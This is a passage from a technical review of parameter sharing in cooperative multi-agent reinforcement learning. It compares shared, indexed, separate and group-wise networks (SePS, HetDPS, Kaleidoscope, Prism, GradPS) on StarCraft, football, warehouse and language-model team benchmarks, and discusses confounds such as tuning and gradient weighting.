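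The policy Diamond Attention learned on XOR didn't carry over to a larger team. After training with two players and three actions, it never succeeded with three players, while players choosing at random would have succeeded 22% of the time. The Multi-Agent Transformer reached 44% when it sampled its actions. Diamond Attention probably failed because two players need only two roles, so it never learned what a third-ranked player should do. With five players and five actions, training didn't converge even when Patil and colleagues added intermediate rewards. Random choices earn the reward in only 3.8% of five-player games, so even agents that can break symmetry rarely see a success to learn from.

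The method generalised better on tasks where agents move around and see each other. After training with four agents on covering landmarks and collecting food, the policy could run with two to eight agents, and it did better than the two other methods that allowed different team sizes. On the food task, however, a version without the random ranking did about as well. Food kept reappearing in random places, so the agents were already in different situations and had less need for random numbers.

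The StarCraft result is harder to explain. Patil and colleagues trained the network on SMAClite's version of 2s3z and tested it on the larger map 3s5z without further training.

| Version of the network | 2s3z (training map) | 3s5z (no further training) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| No ranking | 100% | 0% |
| Dropout instead of ranking | 100% | 0% |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the last row suggests that noise alone doesn't account for the transfer. Patil and colleagues conclude that the ranking distinguishes agents in a way that still works when the situation changes. But the agents without a ranking won every battle on the training map, so they had no trouble acting differently there. The ranking may instead prepare the network for other team sizes. On 2s3z, an agent with the ranking considers between zero and four teammates,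 depending on the number it draws. An agent without it always considers all four, then has to consider seven on 3s5z. A control that hid a varying number of teammates without ranking them could distinguish the two explanations.

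## Shared, indexed and separate networks compared in experiments

A shared network that takes an agent index as input can represent the same policies as separate networks, so any difference in practice must come from training. The cleanest way to measure that difference is to change only the sharing while keeping the algorithm and task fixed.

### Ten StarCraft maps

Fu and colleagues trained three versions of MAPPO on SMAC. The table gives each version's median win rate, in per cent, over six training runs.

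| Map | Agents | Unit types in team | Shared with index | Shared, no index | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | one | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | one | 89 | 35 | 44 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | one | 88 | 80 | 11 |
| corridor | 6 | one | 100 | 93 | 82 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | one | 97 | 87 | 78 |
| 2s3z | 5 | two | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 3s5z | 8 | two | 97 | 95 | 80 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | two | 84 | 42 | 38 |
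| 1c3s5z | 9 | three | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| MMM2 | 10 | three | 91 | 92 | 13 |

The indexed network did best on every map except MMM2, where it scored less than two points below the version without an index. The figures for the indexed and separate networks match those in the MAPPO paper by Yu and colleagues, so the two papers almost certainly report the same runs and don't provide independent evidence.

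Separate networks won only 13% of battles on MMM2, where Marines, Marauders and a Medivac fight together. This is evidence against the idea that differences between units make sharing harmful. In SMAC, a unit's own type is part of its observation, so a shared network can already treat a Medivac differently from a Marine. This also explains why the index did not help there. Separate networks each learn from a tenth of the team's data, and seven of them must independently learn to control a Marine.

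Unit type predicts the results poorly on the other maps too. The indexed network led separate networks by an average of about 29 points on the five mixed maps and 33 on the five uniform ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that separate networks suffer in large teams, but nine separate networks trailed by only one point on 1c3s5z, while five trailed by 45 on 5m_vs_6m. Map difficulty predicts the gap better. Separate networks trailed by more than 40 points on the four maps where the indexed network had its lowest win rates, and the gap was under 20 points on the other six.

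Each separate network is about as large as the shared one but gets less data. Having less data would hurt most on hard maps, which matches the results. Fu and colleagues, however, attribute the losses of separate networks to "model size".

The index produced its largest gain, 54 points, on 5m_vs_6m, where all five units are Marines. The network can't tell them apart by type, so the index gives it information it otherwise lacks. The second-largest gain, 42 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, is less certain because the indexed runs had a standard deviation of 34 points.

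These experiments changed the critic along with the policy. The indexed version gave the agent index to both, and the separate version trained one critic per agent. Since all agents earn the same team reward, their critics estimate nearly the same quantity, so training them separately leaves each critic with less data for little benefit. Separate policies with one shared critic might have done better than the last column suggests.

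### Football favours separate networks more often

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between indexed and separate networks in Google Research Football, a simulated football game with short practice scenarios. The table gives median success rates in per cent over six runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Scenario | Shared with index | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 90.7 (1.5) | 90.2 (1.7) |
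| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5 (6.7) | 92.4 (2.6) |
| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2 (2.0) | 67.8 (3.4) |
| Corner | 27.3 (1.3) | 21.6 (2.4) |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 (8.8) | 53.3 (3.5) |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 (3.1) | 78.8 (1.5) |

Separate networks did better by 10 to 13 points in three scenarios, about the same in two, and worse by six points on corners. But each player received its own rewards for scoring and for progress towards the goal, rather than a team reward, so each separate network learned from a signal about its own player. In StarCraft, a separate network has to infer its agent's contribution from a reward that depends on the whole team, and has less data to do it. The football results might therefore not hold with a team reward.

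Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some agent-specific information, and trying separate networks if the team is small. The StarCraft results support the first recommendation, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from the football results.

### Nine algorithms with and without sharing

In the broadest comparison, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five training runs each. They always gave the shared networks an agent index, so the comparison is again between indexed and separate networks. Sharing raised average returns in every group of tasks except simple payoff games, though they note that these averages "do not seem statistically significant". The differences are clearer for individual algorithms and tasks.

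The next table gives the win rates, in per cent, on five SMAC maps at the best point in training. The first number in each pair is for a shared network and the second is for separate networks.

| Map | MAPPO | QMIX | VDN | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 / 100 | 85 / 84 | 74 / 64 | 34 / 79 |
| 3s5z | 96 / 94 | 94 / 70 | 92 / 81 | 81 / 91 |
| corridor | 68 / 1 | 53 / 40 | 44 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
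| MMM2 | 73 / 0 | 89 / 23 | 89 / 58 | 0 / 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 41 / 0 | 43 / 23 | 62 / 11 | 0 / 0 |

Separate networks again did badly on MMM2, now with value-based methods as well as MAPPO. VDN lost much less there than QMIX did.

COMA is the exception, with a higher average return using separate networks on 16 of the 19 tasks outside the payoff games. On a task where three predators chase a faster prey, separate networks raised its return from 8.7 to 19.1. Many of the other differences are small, and COMA was among the weakest algorithms either way. Its win rates on 2s_vs_1sc, 34% and 79%, both have confidence intervals of about ±40 points. COMA's advantage formula doesn't depend on whether agents share weights, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

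The Speaker-Listener task comes close to testing agents with nothing in common. A speaker that can't move sees which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to go there. The agents have different observations and actions, which Papoudakis and colleagues padded and masked to a common format. QMIX scored −11.6 with both shared and separate networks. MAPPO did better with shared networks, scoring −10.7 against −14.4 with separate ones, though its separate runs varied widely. The padded observations and the agent index make it easy for a shared network to distinguish the two roles.

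Separate networks had an advantage in one payoff game, but it rests on only a few runs. Two agents earn 10 per round if one picks the first of three actions and the other picks the third. They earn 2 if both pick the middle one, and receive a penalty if both pick the first or both pick the third. A game lasts 25 rounds, so the best total is 250. With no penalty, every algorithm reached about 250 with or without sharing. With a penalty of 25, all the shared networks reached only about 50. Judging by the averages, five of the 45 runs with separate networks found the best solution. MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, found it in two of its five runs, while MAPPO, independent PPO and MADDPG (another method with a centralised critic) each found it in one of five. With a penalty of 50, none of these methods found it.

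### When tuning changes more than the sharing

Papoudakis and colleagues tuned hyperparameters separately for shared and separate networks, trying many combinations on one task from each group. Fu and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all three versions, largely following the MAPPO paper, whose main experiments used sharing. This could have put separate networks at a disadvantage. On 3s5z, the StarCraft map Papoudakis and colleagues used for tuning, MAPPO's separate networks were only two points behind in their experiments but 17 points behind in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

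Tuning doesn't close the gap between shared and separate networks on every map. In the tuned experiments, MAPPO with separate networks was still 73 points behind on MMM2, close to the 78 points Fu and colleagues measured, and 67 points behind on corridor, where they measured 18. On 3s_vs_5z, MAPPO with separate networks won 94% of battles in one paper and none in the other. Since the algorithm and map were the same, this difference must come from the implementation or settings, and it is far larger than the six-point effect of sharing that Fu and colleagues measured on that map.

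Tuning each method separately can also change the network architecture. For independent PPO on StarCraft, the search selected a recurrent network with 128 units per layer when agents shared parameters, and a network with 64 units and no recurrent layer when they did not. The win rate on 3s_vs_5z was 72% with sharing and 0% without. Earlier experiments with QMIX found that agents need memory to learn the retreat-and-shoot tactic on this map, so the missing recurrent layer may have caused much of the drop.

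*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) lists similar differences. On a task where agents collect food, VDN uses networks with 128 units and a learning rate of 0.0003 with sharing, and 64 units and a rate of 0.0001 without it. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), QMIX, COMA and MAPPO use separate networks only on two tasks where four or five agents spread out over landmarks. These tasks are versions of Cooperative Navigation, for which one policy is provably enough, but the theorem doesn't establish which kind of network trains better.

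One comparison in Papoudakis and colleagues' results avoids these problems. The search selected the same settings, including network size, for independent actor–critic learners with and without sharing on the warehouse tasks. In these tasks, identical robots fetch shelves, and the return rises by 1 for each requested shelf they deliver.

| Warehouse | Robots | Shared with index | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
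| Tiny | 2 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Tiny | 4 | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| Small | 4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

Sharing increased returns by almost half in the tiny warehouse and doubled them in the small one, where deliveries were rarest. A robot has to complete a long sequence of moves before it receives any reward, so successes are rare and pooling the team's experience is especially valuable.

These robots all have the same body. The closest evidence on different bodies comes from Kuba and colleagues' experiment with robot joints, but it can't isolate the effect of the bodies because sharing parameters also violated an assumption of their algorithm.

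### What an index reveals in SMAC and SMACv2

In the original SMAC, each unit has the same type and starting position in every battle, so its index reveals both. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the agent index and the time step, to test how well agents could perform with these inputs alone. Such a policy can't react to events in the battle, so it can only learn a fixed sequence of actions for each unit.

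With MAPPO, these policies did as well as policies with full observations on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. All four maps have mixed teams, so the index was enough to give different kinds of unit different behaviour. QMIX also learned useful fixed action sequences on MMM2. Good results with an index on such maps may therefore depend partly on memorising each team's line-up.

Neither algorithm could learn a good fixed sequence on 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, adding an index helped most on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Memorised sequences can't explain those gains, so the agents must have combined the index with what they observed.

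SMACv2 removes the fixed line-up. Before each battle, it randomly assigns each unit one of three types and a starting position. In half of its starting layouts, the enemies mirror the team's positions, and in the other half they surround the team. It also gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. The index still distinguishes agents, but it no longer indicates their type or position. Policies given only the index and time step failed on every map.

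Ellis and colleagues compared algorithms on SMACv2, but not ways of sharing parameters. QMIX and MAPPO reached similar win rates on most maps, and QMIX was well ahead on two. MAPPO and independent PPO were nearly identical. SMACv2's random unit types should weaken the case for separate networks, since the network for unit 3 might control a Marine in one battle and a Medivac in the next. Each separate network would have to learn every type from its own share of the data, while a shared network would learn each type from the whole team's data. Running shared, indexed and separate networks on SMACv2 would test this, and would show how much of the index's benefit in SMAC came from fixed line-ups.

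A harder variant also makes agents of the same type observe different things. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but in the strictest setting its teammates can't see it, even from close by. QMIX and MAPPO both struggled in that setting, although they nearly solved some of the same battles when every unit could see the enemies in range.

### Teams of language models

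The choice between shared and separate weights also arises in teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), which presents a training framework for such teams, describes a fully shared team as one model that plays every role, with different prompts, inputs and positions in the workflow. The role prompt takes the place of an agent index. Separate models use more memory and computation, so many experiments instead give each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a large model whose own weights stay fixed.

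In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one role searches for information and the other writes an answer. Both use the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters overtook it and kept extending their lead. The researchers suggest that the roles first benefit from each other's data and later interfere with each other. The advantage for separate adapters is the opposite of the usual StarCraft result. Both roles start from a model that can already read and write, so they probably have fewer basic skills to learn from pooled data.

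*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* compares one adapter for the whole team with one per role, across three workflows, two subjects and three model sizes. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every case and usually reached higher peak accuracy. The table gives peak accuracy in per cent on mathematics problems for the workflow in which three voters solve a problem independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.

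| Model size (parameters) | One adapter | One adapter per role |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 4 billion | 59.4 | 68.2 |

The three voters share an adapter in both versions, so only the aggregator has separate weights. Each combination had one training run, and differences of less than about two points are within the noise.

Much of this gap came from how the training code weighted the roles. It averaged the error over the words of each answer, so a short answer counted as much as a long one. The aggregator writes far less than the voters, so it received well over its proportional share of the shared gradient, and the voters learned slowly. With each role weighted by its average answer length, the shared adapter for the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak.

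Its accuracy then declined, as it had with separate adapters. The separate adapters had a related problem. The code updated the voters' adapter three times per training step, once for each voter, and its answers became less stable. Merging the three updates into one kept the fast learning and delayed the decline. Differences in gradient weights and update counts can therefore easily confound a comparison of shared and separate weights.

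Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, identify another possible distortion. GRPO, a common training method for language models, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Some roles may act mostly in attempts that are going badly. If the rewards attached to role $k$'s outputs have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its expected squared gradient is multiplied by roughly

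$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose 90% of attempts succeed, but only half of a repair agent's outputs belong to successful attempts. The factor is then $(0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 \approx 4.6$, which can make training unstable. Feng and colleagues instead compare each reward with the mean and standard deviation for its own role. This improved results on mathematics and search tasks with both shared and separate models. The workflow experiments above used the same correction for both kinds of adapter, so this problem doesn't explain the results of those experiments. Separate weights also let Feng and colleagues use smaller, cheaper models for simpler roles, which is impossible with full sharing.

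Neither shared nor separate policies perform best on every language-model task. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also evaluates shared and role-specific policies, and according to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, the better choice in that evaluation depends on the task and the model size. The theoretical analysis in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* suggests one reason. If a task splits into independent parts, the hardest part determines how much data separate policies need. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and separate policies lose some of their advantage. The analysis assumes that the total reward is the sum of a separate term for each role, but the workflow experiments gave every role the same reward for the final answer.

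As a further control in the workflow experiments, the researchers trained one model to solve problems alone, then used it in every role without any team training. It matched or beat the trained teams in the voting workflow and in one where a planner directs three workers. A trained team did better only in a workflow where an evaluator sends answers back to a generator for revision, and only with separate adapters. In that team, the evaluator learned to return unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next attempt.

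## Sharing only part of the network or sharing within groups

The voting team in the last section had three voters that shared an adapter and an aggregator with its own, a compromise between one set of weights for the whole team and one set per agent. Other methods give each group of agents its own network, let each agent use its own part of a single network, or share every layer except the last. In the eight-agent network counted earlier, giving each agent its own output layer brings the total to 35,864 weights, compared with 30,859 for one shared network and 246,872 for separate ones. HyperMARL, by Tessera and colleagues, instead uses one network to generate the weights of all the others.

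The table shows how many numbers some of these options store during training, for eight agents and a single 64 × 64 weight matrix.

| What agents share | What can differ | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | Nothing | 4,096 |
| The whole matrix within each of two groups | The matrix, between groups | 8,192 |
| One matrix | Which neurons each agent uses | 4,608 |
| One matrix | Which individual weights each agent uses | 36,864 |
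| The matrix's singular vectors (explained below) | How strongly each agent uses them | 8,768 |
| Nothing | The whole matrix | 32,768 |

Learning which individual weights each agent should use takes more memory than eight separate matrices, because every agent needs a threshold for every weight. This approach can still learn faster than separate networks because it pools the team's data.

### Grouping agents before training

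Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues introduced selective parameter sharing, or SePS, in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*. The agents first act at random while the algorithm records their observations, actions and rewards. It then trains two networks together. An encoder receives only an agent's number $i$ and returns a probability distribution over a short vector $v$, the agent's embedding. A decoder receives $v$ with the agent's observation $o$ and action $u$, and predicts the reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$. Training maximises

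$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q(v \mid i)}\big[\log p(r, o' \mid o, u, v)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(v \mid i)\,\|\,p(v)\big).$$

The first term measures prediction accuracy. The second is a penalty that grows as the agent's distribution $q$ moves away from a standard distribution $p(v)$, which keeps the encoder from storing much unnecessary detail. The observation and action go straight to the decoder, so the embedding can improve the predictions only by describing how agent $i$ differs from its teammates.

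K-means clustering then groups agents with similar embeddings, and each group gets one network without an agent index. SePS therefore detects differences in rewards and in how observations respond to actions. It allows different policies between groups but not within them.

The experiments used a simple actor–critic method. In the spread task, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its colour but can't see its own colour. In the warehouse, each robot earns a reward only for delivering shelves of its own colour. The table gives the best average return during training.

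| Task | Agents | SePS | Shared with index | Shared, no index | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, three colours | 15 | −180 | −221 | −612 | −190 |
| Spread, five colours, unequal groups | 30 | −379 | −722 | −1,339 | −388 |
| Spread, four types with different observations | 200 | −2,523 | −4,086 | −6,825 | too costly |
| Warehouse, two types | 4 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Warehouse, two types | 16 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
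| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10 | 179 | 168 | 129 | 72 |

The networks without an index did badly on the spread task because the agents had no information about their own colour. The indexed network is a fairer comparison, and SePS clearly beat it on this task. On MMM2 the gap was smaller than the variation between runs, and with 16 warehouse robots the indexed network's standard deviation was 15. Enlarging the indexed network in proportion to the number of colours didn't solve a ten-agent version of the spread task. Christianos and colleagues conclude that the agents were interfering with one another's learning.

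The comparison does not include a shared network that receives each agent's group number instead of its individual number, so SePS's advantage could come from either its separate weights or the information about which agents are alike.

SePS found groups that matched the agents' types in every task and training run. With 30 agents on the spread task, a training step took about half as long as with separate networks. But SePS doesn't change the groups once it has assigned them. If agents face the same task at first and different tasks later, the early data may not distinguish them.

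### Regrouping during training

Hu and colleagues address this problem with HetDPS, which repeats the grouping as the agents learn. It uses their overall measure of difference, described earlier, which covers an agent's next state, next observation and reward. At regular intervals, the algorithm does the following:

1. It trains the measure's network on recent data and compares the probability distributions that the network returns for each pair of agents. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other.
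2. It groups the agents with affinity propagation, a clustering method that chooses the number of groups itself.
3. It matches the new groups to the old ones so that as many agents as possible keep their network.

Suppose three Stalkers and one Zealot share one network while four other Zealots share a second. If the next grouping separates the two types, the Zealot that was with the Stalkers switches to the second network and every other agent keeps the network it had. When a group splits, the new group starts with a copy of an existing network, and when groups merge, the algorithm keeps one of their networks or averages the networks' weights.

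Grouping agents by the distance between their policies would be circular, because agents that share a network without an agent index have identical policies even if the task requires them to differ.

Hu and colleagues combined HetDPS with MAPPO and compared it with full sharing, separate networks, SePS and four other methods. HetDPS did best or about as well as the best on four spread tasks and eight StarCraft maps. Its groups matched the unit types on the two harder mixed maps but often did not on the two easier ones. On MMM, one of the easier maps, the agents tended towards similar policies. The team is the same on the easier 3s5z and the harder 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so unit types alone can't explain the different groupings. Hu and colleagues infer that harder battles call for coordination between types. The groupings could also differ because the agents visited different states on the two maps,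 since the distances depend on training data.

HetDPS trained at 0.71 times the speed of full sharing, so a run takes about 40% longer. SePS trained at 0.99 times the speed of full sharing, and separate networks at 0.95 times. The number of distances HetDPS computes also grows with the square of the team size.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that HetDPS does not need tuning for each task. On the spread tasks, regrouping every 20 updates instead of every 2,000 made almost no difference. With 15 agents and three colours, average rewards ranged only from −9.5 to −11.2. This makes the method easier to use, but suggests that frequent regrouping contributed little on these tasks, where an agent's colour never changes.

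### Giving each agent part of one network

Agents that share one network can also behave differently if each uses a different subset of the neurons. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Sung (2023) choose each agent's neurons at random before training and keep the choice fixed. If each agent loses a random 10% of a 64-neuron layer, two agents have about 52 active neurons in common, and about 12 are active for only one of them. Training updates the common neurons with both agents' data.

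Kim and Sung object that an agent index only shifts the first hidden layer. Their masks can also change which neurons are active in later layers, and make the agents differ from the start of training. But the masks don't depend on the agents' characteristics, so the masks of two identical Marines differ as much as those of a Marine and a Medivac. Kim and Sung still report faster training and better final results than other ways of sharing, with both QMIX and an actor–critic method.

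*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) proposes AdaPS, a method in which all agents in a group use the same subnetwork. AdaPS finds the groups as SePS does, then feeds the centre of each group into a fixed, randomly initialised network whose output determines which neurons are active for that group. The subnetworks of different groups share some neurons.

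On the spread task with 30 agents and three colours, AdaPS needed the weights of one network, compared with three for SePS and 30 for separate networks. Separate networks scored best there, with AdaPS close behind. AdaPS did best on a foraging task. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that SePS learned inefficiently on that task because it divided the data between groups. In the warehouse, every method except sharing without an index performed similarly, unlike in the SePS experiments.

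### Kaleidoscope's learned masks

Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, let training decide which individual weights each agent uses. Agent $i$ has a learned threshold $c_i^k$ between 0 and 1 for each shared weight $\theta^k$, and uses

$$\theta_i^k = \begin{cases} \theta^k & \text{if } |\theta^k| > c_i^k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, three shared weights could give two agents these networks:

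| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1's threshold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Agent 1 uses | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Agent 2's threshold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 uses | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two agents can both use the same weight, or one can switch it off, but they can't use different non-zero values for it. For example, agent 1 can't use −0.3 where agent 2 uses 0.3.

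Nothing so far would keep the agents' masks apart, so Kaleidoscope adds a bonus for differences between them:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k |\theta^k|\, |m_i^k - m_j^k|,$$

where $m_i^k$ is 1 if agent $i$ uses weight $k$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the agents differ on weights 2 and 3, so each ordering of the pair contributes $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. The algorithm also occasionally restarts weights that every agent has switched off.

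Li, Pan and Zhang tested Kaleidoscope with QMIX on two particle tasks and three SMACv2 battles, and with MATD3, an actor–critic method for continuous actions, on six simulated robots whose joints were divided among agents. They compared it to shared networks with and without an index, separate networks, SePS, Kim and Sung's random masks, and a shared network with a separate output layer for each agent. Kaleidoscope had the best results overall.

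In one particle task, four identical predators hunt two prey. All four chased the same prey under full sharing, but they split up and surrounded both with Kaleidoscope. SePS would have no basis for putting these predators in different groups, because they have the same abilities and goals.

The trained networks needed 68% as much arithmetic as an indexed network on the robot tasks, 89% on SMACv2 and 90% on the particle tasks. These figures exclude operations on switched-off weights. Ordinary matrix code still multiplies by the zeros, so the actual saving depends on the software and hardware. The researchers acknowledge that separate masks may not work for hundreds of agents, since their largest team had ten. They suggest giving each group of agents one mask instead.

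### Prism's shared singular vectors

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce the cost of learned masks by rewriting each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_j \lambda_j\, \ell_j\, r_j^\top.$$

Part $j$ measures how strongly the input matches the pattern $r_j$, then adds that amount of the pattern $\ell_j$ to the output, scaled by the singular value $\lambda_j$. The vectors $\ell_j$ and $r_j$ are the singular vectors. In Prism all agents share them, along with some of the singular values. Each agent scales the remaining singular values by its own mask:

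$$m_i^j = \max\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_{\max}} - c_i^j,\ 0\right),$$

where $c_i^j$ is again a learned threshold between 0 and 1 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of the maskable values.

Suppose two maskable singular values are 4 and 2. An agent with thresholds 0.2 and 0.7 has masks of 0.8 and 0, so its singular values become 3.2 and 0. A second agent with thresholds 0.9 and 0.1 has masks of 0.1 and 0.4, so its singular values become 0.4 and 0.8. The two agents' networks use the same patterns in very different proportions. Prism adds a bonus for masks that differ between agents, much like Kaleidoscope's, and a penalty that keeps the singular vectors close to perpendicular.

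A 64 × 64 matrix needs at most 64 thresholds per agent, whereas Kaleidoscope needs 4,096. Kim and colleagues measured the share of all stored numbers taken up by masks on a simulated swimming robot:

| Agents | Random neuron masks | Kaleidoscope | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 9% | 94% | 2% |
| 128 | 25% | 99% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 32% | 99.9% | 15% |

These percentages make Prism look more memory-efficient than it is in small teams, because they count the singular vectors as ordinary weights. For a square matrix, the singular vectors contain twice as many numbers as the matrix itself, so Prism takes more memory than separate networks for two agents and less for three or more.

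Kim and colleagues report that Prism was competitive with the alternatives, and often better, on foraging, SMACv2 and simulated robots. It also remained competitive when they adjusted network widths so that all methods had the same number of weights, and again with half as many. They tested it only with methods that reuse old data, so its performance with MAPPO is unknown.

### Splitting neurons when gradients conflict

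The methods so far look for differences between agents or encourage them throughout the network. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies the neurons that sharing harms. In these "futile neurons", updates cancel because the agents' gradients conflict. For example, if four agents' gradients for one weight are 3, 2, −2 and −3, they add up to zero and the weight doesn't change.

*GradPS* introduces clones of such a neuron during training. If agents 1 and 2 use one clone and agents 3 and 4 use another, the clones' gradients are 5 and −5 and both can learn. Qin and colleagues point out that agents using the same clone still pool their gradients. The rest of the network remains shared, so the extra memory depends on how many neurons have conflicting gradients. Qin and colleagues report diverse policies and promising performance.

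This approach can detect that identical agents need different roles if the need shows up in their gradients. But gradients from a small batch are noisy and may cancel by chance, in which case the algorithm would divide the data for no benefit.

The conflict may also be narrower than these methods assume. *HPS* (hyperspherical parameter sharing) separates each gradient into a part that changes a weight vector's length and a part that changes its direction. The agents' gradients largely agreed on direction but differed substantially on length. If this holds generally, agents could share the directions of their weight vectors and keep only the lengths separate.

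### Giving different actions different slots

A unified action space deals with a more specific conflict, in which one output has different meanings for different agents. Yu, Lin and colleagues give attacks and heals separate outputs. The designer decides which actions have different meanings, so the method doesn't have to detect them. On MMM2 it adds ten outputs, or 650 parameters for a network with 64 units before its last layer.

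The full method also trains the agents to predict the other group's choices, so Yu, Lin and colleagues tested the separate slots and the prediction task individually. With six Marines and two Medivacs against 15 Marines, the slots clearly improved QMIX, while the prediction task helped only late in training and gave unstable results. With eight Marines and three Medivacs against 21 Marines, the prediction task helped QMIX more than the slots did. For MAPPO on that map, the slots alone performed about as well as the full method by the end of training.

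They also compared the full method with GHQ, a version of QMIX that puts Marines and Medivacs in separate groups with their own networks. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Battle | QMIX | GHQ | QMIX with unified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 85 | 85 | 99 |
| 8 Marines, 3 Medivacs against 21 Marines | 30 | 66 | 84 |
| 8 Marines, 4 Medivacs against 23 Marines | 13 | 54 | 81 |

A single network with unambiguous slots did better on all three maps than separate networks for the two types. The single network also used the prediction task, which helped it, but the result suggests that fixing the action format may be worth trying before dividing the team into groups.

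### Do the gains come from suitable groups or from diversity?

Random masks make agents different without regard to what the agents are like, so their success suggests that diversity can help by itself. Kaleidoscope's experiments partly support this. Removing the bonus for different masks hurt performance more than any other change. Without the bonus, masking lowered performance, which Li, Pan and Zhang attribute to each agent having fewer weights. But fixed masks did worse than learned ones, so how the agents differ matters too. Too large a bonus also lowered performance.

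The value of diversity also depends on the task. Removing Prism's diversity bonus was especially harmful on a four-legged robot with one agent per leg. On SMACv2, the strength of the bonus mattered less, and sharing more of the singular values sped up learning. Kim and colleagues call SMACv2 homogeneous because its agents do well by behaving alike, for example by all attacking the nearest enemy. Li, Pan and Zhang call it heterogeneous because its units have different types. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first is about policies and the second is about dynamics. A method based only on unit types could easily separate these agents more than necessary.

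Some of the gains did not come from differences between agents. On the four-legged robot, writing a fully shared, indexed network in Prism's factored form improved it even without the diversity bonus. In Kaleidoscope's robot experiments, part of the improvement came from using five critics with masked weights, which gave better value estimates. In the SMACv2 experiments, Kaleidoscope used one mask per unit type instead of one per agent, so the researchers had already supplied suitable groups.

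SePS provides the best evidence for grouping by type, particularly in the warehouse, where it beat both separate networks and the indexed network. A stronger test, which neither the SePS nor the HetDPS experiments include, would assign the same agents to random groups of the same sizes. If random groups did as well, the benefit would have to come from diversity or from having more weights.

### What happens when the groups are wrong

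The four gradients from the GradPS example show how much the choice of groups can matter. By the earlier formula, a small step of size $\eta$ improves the return by $\eta$ times the sum of the groups' squared gradients.

| Groups | Gradient for each group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents together | 0 | 0 |
| Four separate agents | 3, 2, −2, −3 | 26$\eta$ |
| Agents 1 and 2; agents 3 and 4 | 5, −5 | 50$\eta$ |
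| Agents 1 and 3; agents 2 and 4 | 1, −1 | 2$\eta$ |
| Agents 1 and 4; agents 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Sharing weights within the right groups makes the team improve almost twice as fast as giving each agent separate weights, but sharing within the wrong groups of the same size is little or no better than full sharing.

Christianos and colleagues varied the number of groups for nine warehouse robots of three colours. Too few groups lowered the return, while too many made little difference. Adding groups must eventually lower the return, though, because giving each robot its own network in a similar eight-robot warehouse produced a return of 0.3, compared with 20.9 for SePS with two groups. A few extra groups are probably safer than too few, as long as each group still has enough data.

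A fixed number of groups may also explain why SePS did poorly in the Prism experiments. On the foraging task, Kim and colleagues used two groups for a team of three, so at least one agent had to learn alone. They attribute the poor results to SePS's reliance on early data, which could also have contributed. In the original SePS experiments, with 12 foragers, SePS scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for both the indexed and the separate networks.

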